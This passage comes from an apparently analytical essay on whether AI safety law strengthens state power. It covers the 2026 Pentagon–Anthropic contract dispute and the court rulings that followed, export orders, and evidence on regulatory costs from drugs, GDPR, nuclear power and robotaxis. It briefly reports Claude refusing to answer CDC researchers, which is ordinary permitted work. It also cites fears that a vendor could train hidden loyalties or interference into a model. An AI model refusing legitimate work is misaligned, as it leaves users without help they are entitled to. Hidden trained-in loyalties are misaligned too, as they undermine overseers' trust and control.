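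Caplan considers moving towards world government the greatest political danger, because it would remove the free countries that expose a tyranny's failures. Tabarrok's 2022 essay reaches a similar conclusion by considering what it would take to police dangerous inventions. Free countries could also disappear one at a time, without a world government. In Amodei's scenario of several repressive AI powers, future leaders would have no freer country to envy. This loss of freedom could begin with democracies using surveillance to weaken their political opposition.

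## Whether safety rules on companies restrain or strengthen the state

Safety laws could help prevent governments from abusing AI if they applied to the agencies most able to abuse it. Most of these laws do not cover armies and intelligence services, so people who fear the state often conclude that regulation restrains only companies. Some also think it gives officials new power over those companies.

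### Who the laws leave out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption applies to any kind of organisation, so a private arms maker gets it as well as an army. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, which limited how far the Act could go.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police for crowd control, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public keeps its duties when an army becomes a customer, though the army can still use the model for military purposes.

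The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty applies first to public authorities and gives each country some choice about how to deal with companies, but it excludes national defence entirely. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, provided those activities comply with international law.

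California's frontier AI law excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois laws do not cover government agencies either. The states could not have done much more, because the US Constitution generally prevents them from regulating federal agencies, and only Congress could pass a law that binds the Pentagon.

Buterin was therefore largely right about armies, but the claim that regulation leaves the state's AI untouched is too broad. The AI Act's ban on social scoring applies to public authorities, and its high-risk duties will cover many systems that police, border guards and welfare offices use. Exempting an army also gives it no new power. Safety rules would strengthen the state only if they weakened companies relative to it or gave officials a new way to control companies.

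### Andreessen's account of the Biden administration

Marc Andreessen says that Biden officials planned to limit AI to two or three large companies, which the government would protect from competition and direct. In December 2024 he told Bari Weiss, on her podcast *Honestly*, that he had heard this from officials at meetings in Washington that May. He said they told him "don't fund AI startups", because the government would not allow them to exist. He called the arrangement a "government cocoon", and said he was paraphrasing. Howard had feared a similar outcome from rules that let only a few organisations keep full models.

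Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three, gave a different account when Weiss asked him about it later that month. He said he had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies, but that nobody had proposed letting only a few companies build AI and telling them what to do.

Both men had a stake in the matter. Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, was explaining why he had supported Donald Trump, and Altman would not have wanted to appear to benefit from a government cartel. They may also have attended different meetings, so both accounts could be honest.

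The administration's actual measures were much milder than the plan Andreessen described. Its 2023 order required companies to report very large training runs but did not require a licence. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models, which anyone can download, and recommended monitoring them instead. In its last days the administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the most advanced chips and closed models. The rule exempted open models, and the Trump administration withdrew it before most of its requirements took effect.

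None of these measures stopped anyone from founding an AI company or investing in one, so Andreessen's account is weak evidence of what safety regulation has done. He may still be right about what some officials wanted, since we cannot tell from these measures what officials might have tried in a second term.

The same administration also limited the state's own use of AI. In October 2024 it barred military and intelligence agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But these limits were presidential policy, which a later president can change without Congress.

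### Two limits in a military contract

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much power the American government already has over an AI company that refuses a demand. Most of the facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of the two resulting cases.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting and built a version called Claude Gov for national-security work. In July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous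 warfare.

Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

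At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

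### The measures of February and March 2026

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that would have covered work unrelated to defence.

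OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of these measures, Fortune (2026) reported.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo, arguing that the company had become an unacceptable threat during the negotiations. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with the memo.

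The Pentagon also kept using the product it had called a threat. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. This is weaker evidence of bad faith than the email, because replacing software during a war takes longer than condemning its supplier.

### The Pentagon's case

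The Pentagon's main argument is that military decisions should be made by the elected president and by commanders who answer to him and to Congress, which makes the laws that bind the armed forces. It argues that if a company can forbid a lawful operation, its executives have power over national defence that no voter gave them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He said the president and the American people should control the military's future, rather than "unelected tech executives".

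This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's two limits are wise. Another company might refuse to let the military use its model to defend Taiwan, or to help a government the company dislikes. Officials would then have to ask each supplier which wars it approved of. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

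The Pentagon also worried that Claude could fail during an operation. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. Officers under attack by a swarm of drones might have only seconds to respond. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He feared that if the company objected to one operation, it might try to obstruct the next.

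This fear was harder to dismiss because nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned. Michael's memo described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or ways for Anthropic to interfere. Two of the three appeals judges took the problem seriously at the hearing. Judge Gregory Katsas said that even without the more dramatic claims, the Pentagon would still be concerned that the model was unpredictable.

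The Pentagon buys much of its equipment through contractors, who may build Claude into their own products. On CNBC on 20 November 2026, Michael said Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and software for managing battles. He argued that a model with those restrictions would be of little use to a supply chain made up of weapons developers. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits in the court record, and Anthropic had offered to drop most of its other restrictions.

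According to an early analysis in Lawfare, an American law and national security site, Claude did raise some real problems of vendor reliability from the government's point of view.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular operation. Before the designation, he assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael mentioned. He also offered several times to help the military switch to another supplier.

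Anthropic's reason for the limit on weapons was technical. Based on its own training and testing, it thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Suppliers often tell customers what a product cannot safely do. An aircraft maker, for example, can state a maximum load without claiming a veto over where the air force flies.

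The limit on surveillance rested partly on Amodei's argument, also made in his January essay, that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Some evidence supports this. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged buying phone location data from commercial brokers, and it thought it could search the data without a warrant. An analyst could use such data to follow only a few people, but an AI system might follow millions. An "all lawful uses" clause could therefore permit surveillance that Congress had never considered.

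This part of Anthropic's case is more vulnerable to the Pentagon's objection. A company has expert knowledge of what its model can do, but it has no special authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Anthropic's strongest reply is that it was refusing to sell a service and had no way to stop the government from buying another company's model and using it for surveillance.

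Anthropic's evidence also rebutted most of the fears about sabotage. Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models. But Anthropic could still train unwanted behaviour into a future version, and tests might miss it. Forethought has the same worry about secret loyalties.

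### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in the California case in March. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war.

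On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five main claims, according to Mondaq's summary, but not on the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misapplied section 3252 of the law on the armed forces. Congress passed that section after worrying in 2010 that global supply chains left military computers open to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which is very different from openly stating terms, as Anthropic had done.

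Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose whichever AI supplier it likes. She objected to the measures that went further, including the ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose that ban.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government, with Katsas writing the majority opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), whose definition of a supply-chain risk covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority did not read "manipulate" as requiring a bad motive. In the majority's view, Anthropic had manipulated Claude simply by training it not to do certain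 tasks.

The majority thought Hegseth's concern was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on the operation that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned and on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency. That agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

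| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, though Henderson thought it did |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic rejected a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
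| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly everything | The government |

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since the wording differs, but that doesn't easily explain their disagreement about motive. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. But Michael's memo setting out the government's reasons listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that had raised its risk level. The failed negotiations were probably the main cause, since Hegseth had made his threat conditional on them, but the memo suggests that public criticism also contributed.

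Henderson thought the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her reading has practical advantages, because the majority's could apply to many ordinary suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics firm would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, criticised the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

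On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November, the court had not announced a decision.

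For now both rulings stand, so the government can keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain but cannot rely on the designation that Lin struck down. Anthropic has survived the exclusion. In the spring several parts of the government were using or preparing to use its Mythos model, and its shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have been able to refuse.

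### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, a government export order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until July. No frontier safety law required the withdrawal.

The order is easiest to defend as security policy. In May, Michael had called an earlier Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding weaknesses in software. Governments have long restricted exports of weapons, encryption and advanced chips for similar reasons. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, so Anthropic does not oppose export controls in general. A temporary restriction on a powerful hacking tool could be justified if it gave defenders time to repair their systems.

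People who worry about state control can accept that reason and still object to the power, which Kalash counts as a form of soft nationalisation. If officials can take a company's best product off the market, the company has reason to please them in other negotiations. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, so the possibility of pressure is worth examining, but the timing alone does not show that the order was retaliation.

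Whether the export order was over-regulation depends on what it prevented. Going several weeks without the models was a loss for customers, but the loss would be justified if the order stopped even one serious attack on a hospital network or power grid. Critics of safety regulation should be as willing to ask whether an export order is over-regulation as they are to ask it about a state reporting law, since the export order actually removed a product from use.

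Export law also gives companies fewer protections than most regulation does. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts many decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from ordinary judicial review. A safety agency under normal administrative law would have to explain its rules in advance, and a company could more easily challenge them in court.

### Soft nationalisation

Officials can also gain influence over companies by giving them money or permission. In August 2025 the American government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting subsidies it had already promised into shares. It took no seat on the board. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a government stake half that size.

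The government can also gain a veto over a company's decisions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company might let a president block the release of a model, or object if the company refused a military contract. Sanders's plan for public ownership would give the government far more shares, but the president's control would depend on who voted those shares.

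Governments can also raise revenue by selling permissions. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The government had restricted those chips because it thought China might use them for military purposes, and a payment does not reduce that danger. The agreement supports Tabarrok's warning that officials will use a law for purposes other than its own. However, the government was using export law, which supporters of AI safety regulation did not create.

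The government could combine these methods. Suppose it owned part of one AI company, bought most of its AI services there, and excluded a rival that had refused its terms. It would have an interest in the first company's profits and little reason to regulate it strictly. This would be regulatory capture in both directions, with the company influencing its regulator and the regulator directing the company. The military would also have fewer independent suppliers, which would weaken what Forethought considers an important protection against a coup.

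### Where the powers came from

Almost none of these powers came from AI safety law.

| What the government did or threatened | Legal source | Was the aim AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded Anthropic from military supply chains | Procurement laws, including FASCSA | No |
| Threatened to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits | Defense Production Act of 1950 | No |
| Issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law | Partly, if it aimed to prevent misuse |
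| Took a stake in Intel | Mainly subsidies under a 2022 law on chip manufacturing | No |
| Received a golden share in U.S. Steel | Law on foreign takeovers | No |
| Required reports on large training runs, 2023–25 | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Yes |

The last row partly supports the critics. The reporting rule in President Biden's safety order relied on the same wartime statute that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Supporters of the rule could hardly claim that the statute has nothing to do with AI. But Biden did not create the statute, and Hegseth could have made his threat without the reporting rule.

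The supply-chain laws were also written for a narrower purpose than their use against Anthropic suggests. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for the older law described the risk as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The government has since also restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is much closer to the kind of case Congress had in mind. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, see this as a sign that supply-chain powers are becoming more important in the government's response to emerging security risks.

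These events are evidence against the idea that light regulation keeps the state out of AI. The United States has no federal law on frontier safety, yet its government blacklisted a leading AI company and issued an order that led the company to withdraw two models. Opponents of safety laws who fear the state have more reason to reform procurement and export powers than to repeal California's disclosure rules.

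### Would safety law have made these powers easier to use?

Licensing would have made it easier for the government to put pressure on Anthropic. If the company had needed a federal licence to operate in February 2026, Trump could have threatened its entire business. Without that requirement, it could still sell Claude to banks, hospitals and anyone else with no military work. An independent licensing board might have resisted him, but he could have tried to replace its members or cut its budget. On this point Andreessen, Howard and 1a3orn have a strong case, and the dispute gives them better evidence than they had when they wrote.

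Mandatory testing before release would add less to the state's power. Officials would learn early what a new model could do, and an intelligence agency might then want to use the model's abilities in secret. But several companies already give the government early versions by agreement, so a legal requirement would mainly extend this access to companies that refuse. Clear rules about which agencies could see the results, and for what purposes, could even leave officials less freedom than informal arrangements do.

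Disclosure laws give the state very little power over companies. Anyone, including a government's critics, can read a published safety framework. An official could enforce such a law selectively against a company that had offended the president's party. But the highest penalty under the three state laws is $3 million, which would barely affect a company worth almost $2 trillion.

Some safety laws would have made the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" less dangerous, because the demand covered only what the law allowed. If Congress had prohibited fully autonomous killing and AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, the demand would not have covered either, and the Pentagon could not have objected that a company was setting the limits. The existing frontier AI laws do not prohibit either use.

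The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates another problem for safety law. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, a company could become a supply-chain risk by taking a precaution that a safety law encourages. Suppose a law required models to refuse to help design pathogens, and an army laboratory complained that a company's model would not help with its vaccine research. Under the majority's reading, having a good reason for the refusal would not protect the company. The laboratory's complaint might be justified, but the army and the company should be able to settle it without a blacklisting.

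Congress could prevent this by stating that a restriction a supplier discloses is not a supply-chain risk. It could also require a hearing before any exclusion, except in an emergency, when a judge would review the exclusion soon afterwards. Agencies could still choose a different supplier, as Lin said they may. They would lose only the power to punish a company for refusing to sell on their terms by harming its other business.

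Without a safety statute, companies also have to negotiate with officials case by case. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but the companies signed it seven months after the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and some of them may have found it hard to refuse. A published law would at least define the limits of a company's duties, so the company could refuse further demands with more confidence.

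A safety law adds to the government's powers unless it also restricts them. A law that only regulated companies would have left Hegseth with every option he had in February 2026. Any protection for companies that refuse military uses would have to apply to military purchases. If Congress copied the AI Act's general national-security exemption, that protection would not cover disputes like Anthropic's.

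## What safety regulation has cost in lost benefits

Customers lost several weeks' use of Fable 5 when an export order led Anthropic to withdraw it, but the value of that use is hard to estimate. Economists have had much longer to study older rules, especially those on medicines, personal data and nuclear power. To measure the benefits lost to a rule, they have to estimate what would have happened without it, and most disputes about their results concern that estimate.

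### Medicines after 1962

Since 1938, American companies have had to show the FDA that a new medicine is safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress also made them prove that it works. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe deformities in roughly 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained from the change. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He also used data from before the law to model how many would have appeared without it. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a summary by critics of the agency, the model predicted 41 a year, so it did not indicate that the fall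 would have happened anyway.

Peltzman then compared the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs with the consumer surplus they lost on useful ones, meaning the value they would have received beyond what they paid. The lost surplus was much larger. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

This design does not separate the law's effect from other changes at the time. After thalidomide, companies had seen how much harm a drug could do, and doctors had reason to be warier of new products. Chemists may also have been running out of easy discoveries after the boom in antibiotics. Economists later tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing the United States with Britain, where the 1962 law did not apply. The number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell in both countries, but it fell further in the United States, so the law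 probably caused part of the American decline.

Peltzman may also have underestimated the waste that the law prevented. He found little evidence that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen. But the law led the FDA to re-examine drugs it had cleared since 1938, and by the mid-1980s the agency had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, argue that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide birth defects that prompted it, and that it has caused deaths for six decades by reducing the supply of useful drugs. They are right that thalidomide was mainly a failure of safety. But Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used her powers under the 1938 law to keep the drug off the American market. The disaster is therefore strong evidence for checking safety before sale,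 though it does little to support the 1962 law. Peltzman's figures leave out the benefit of safety checks under the earlier law because he measured only what the 1962 law added.

Patients also had to wait for drugs that eventually arrived. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. High blood pressure causes strokes, so the delay probably killed people. The number of deaths depends on how many patients would have taken the new drugs and how much better those drugs were than the old ones. Another Cato Institute essay reviews several attempts to measure the over-regulation of drugs. It acknowledges that nobody can know a drug's risks and benefits precisely, and reports that policy specialists gave these attempts an "exceedingly chilly reception".

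The economist Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* examines two occasions when the FDA made its process easier or faster. After Congress renewed a law on fees for generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper generics discourage companies from inventing new drugs, but Mulligan found that consumers gained more than they lost. In 2020 the agency authorised Covid vaccines much faster than usual, which he says had unprecedented net benefits. It still required trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so the vaccines support checking products faster but don't justify abandoning the checks.

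### Apps after the GDPR

The GDPR places duties on almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, but it does not make companies wait for official approval of a product. App developers, for example, may need a user's permission before using her data to target advertisements, and she can ask to see her data or have it corrected or erased.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect in May 2018.

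"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" also estimates what users lost. Its model uses demand data to estimate how much people value a wider choice of apps, and entry data to estimate how many developers will build apps. In the model, the GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus by about a third in the long run. Most abandoned apps may be no great loss, but developers cannot tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so halving the number of new apps would remove some future successes along with many failures.

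The study lacks a control group, such as similar apps that the GDPR did not affect. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that its estimate of departures is probably too high for this reason and because it omits a key variable. In 2018, Google also began requiring new apps to support recent versions of Android. If, for example, 33 of every 100 apps left and 15 of those would have left without the GDPR, the law would have removed 18, a little over half the reported effect.

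The estimate also leaves out most of what the law was meant to achieve. European apps became less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper. A woman whose phone no longer reveals her visits to a clinic has gained something even if she uses no more apps than before. Janßen and colleagues do not claim to have estimated the value of that gain. Their result is evidence that the GDPR was costly, but calling the law over-regulation would also require an estimate of what the added privacy was worth.

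### Nuclear power

Safety standards can also make a product so expensive that companies stop building it. American nuclear plants became much more expensive from the 1970s, and critics often blame regulators.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined about 50 years of American data to see which costs had risen and why. Later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first, although construction usually gets cheaper with practice. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* also says that changes in safety rules could account for some of the excess cost.

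The Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, gives regulation a larger role. It cites the finding by Eash-Gates and colleagues that 72 percent of the cost increase in a sample of plants built between 1976 and 1988 came from indirect costs, such as paying engineers and managers. Regulation could raise these costs by requiring more design work, inspections and records. But a badly run project also needs more engineers and managers, so the 72 percent is not an estimate of what regulation cost.

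A third article from the Cato Institute explains why nobody has isolated the share due to regulation. Safety rules multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s, while builders were also making poor design and management decisions. Rule changes did the most damage during construction, because builders had to redo finished work. Some of the changes had good reasons. In 1975, for example, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire in the cables that controlled the reactors' safety systems. The article concludes that nobody knows whether the stricter rules were worth their cost.

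There is a clearer estimate for Germany's nuclear phase-out, though that was a different kind of policy. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government closed almost half the country's reactors at once and planned to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly records and a machine-learning model to estimate how other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power.

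The earlier version of *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with more than 70 percent of it from deaths due to air pollution. Even its highest estimates of the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were far below that. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) gives 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies a value of about $7.6 million or a little more per death. A different value would change the total considerably. The published version gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

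The German case is a limited guide to the effects of other rules. The phase-out was a ban, whereas a safety standard would have let reactors keep running if their owners met its conditions. The deaths also came largely from coal, so closing the reactors would have caused far fewer deaths if clean power had replaced them. Applying the result to AI would require knowing what people would use if an AI system were unavailable, and whether that would be as harmful as coal.

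### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best current example of useful AI that laws can keep from the public, because researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

The main peer-reviewed study of Waymo's safety comes from Waymo itself. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments than human drivers on similar roads. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less common, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

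Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, have since reached a similar result with a different method. For *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, they read companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. That made the crashes comparable with police records of human drivers, who don't report every minor crash.

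| Per million miles on city streets, 2021–24 | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Crashes striking another car from behind (two vehicles) | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Waymo's injury rate was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 68 to 89 percent. Three researchers made subjective judgments about which crashes to count, though at least two had to agree. The study covered about 50 million miles in four cities and no motorways. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, while in Austin its rate was slightly higher, based on very little data. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so the study provides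 little evidence about deaths.

Insurance claims are another check on Waymo's safety record, since they do not depend on what the company tells a regulator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety equipment.

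Teoh and colleagues found that almost half of the driverless Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated how much this affects injury figures across all American operators. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66 percent of those involving human drivers but only 28 percent of those involving driverless cars. The driverless figure rose to 44 percent when Jang counted only cars with someone inside, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the 38-point gap. This weakens the claim that the software drives better, but not the claim that fewer people get hurt, unless the empty cars add traffic.

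### How many injuries a ban could cause

Some places have kept driverless services off the road. In August 2025 New York City gave Waymo its first permit, which allowed tests only with a trained specialist at the wheel, because state law required someone in the driver's seat. California requires separate permits for testing, deployment and charging passengers.

The injuries that such a rule causes by delaying a service in one city can be estimated under six assumptions:

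- The rule is the only obstacle, so the company has the cars, staff and customers to start immediately.
- Its cars would drive 20 million miles a year, about as far as Waymo's drove in Phoenix in 2024.
- They would be as safe as Waymo's cars were in the study by Teoh and colleagues.
- The city's human drivers have the average injury rate from the same study.
- The rule prevents no harm of its own, such as crashes by a less careful operator.
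- Robotaxis replace a known number of miles that people would otherwise have driven.

| | Every mile replaces a human mile | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi miles prevented in a year | 20 million | 20 million |
| Human miles they would have replaced | 20 million | 12 million |
| Human injury crashes avoided | 30 | 18 |
| Robotaxi injury crashes added | 6 | 8 |
| Extra injury crashes in a year because of the rule | 24 | 9 |

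The cautious column counts every Waymo crash with unknown injuries as an injury crash, which raises Waymo's rate from 0.28 to 0.42 per million miles. It also assumes that some robotaxi miles are empty or replace walks or train trips. The final row uses unrounded figures. At the rates in the first column, robotaxis would increase injuries if every 100 miles they drove replaced fewer than about 19 miles of human driving. That is unlikely in Phoenix but more likely in New York, where many passengers would otherwise take the subway.

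The estimated loss is larger using Waymo's own figures. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, a reduction of 82 percent. That is about 3.1 fewer per million miles, or 62 fewer a year in the same imaginary city. The percentage is almost the same as that of Teoh and colleagues, but Waymo uses a much higher crash rate for human drivers, probably in part because it adds an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. Waymo gives a rate of 0.01 crashes per million miles involving serious injury or worse, against 0.21 for human drivers, so a year's delay would mean about 4 more such crashes in that city.

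Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If robotaxis drove 1 percent of those miles, the method in the first column would produce an estimate of about 39,000 fewer injury crashes a year. But 1 percent is 32 billion miles, more than 100 times what Waymo has ever driven, and much of it would be on motorways and rural roads that the study excluded. At that scale, the shortage of cars would probably delay the benefits more than the law would.

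The assumption that the rule prevents no harm is also doubtful. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along the road after a human driver knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented the car's safety. The same permit system had allowed Waymo to operate and expand. A flat ban would have blocked both companies, but with permits California could stop Cruise and leave Waymo on the road.

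### AI products that reached Europe late

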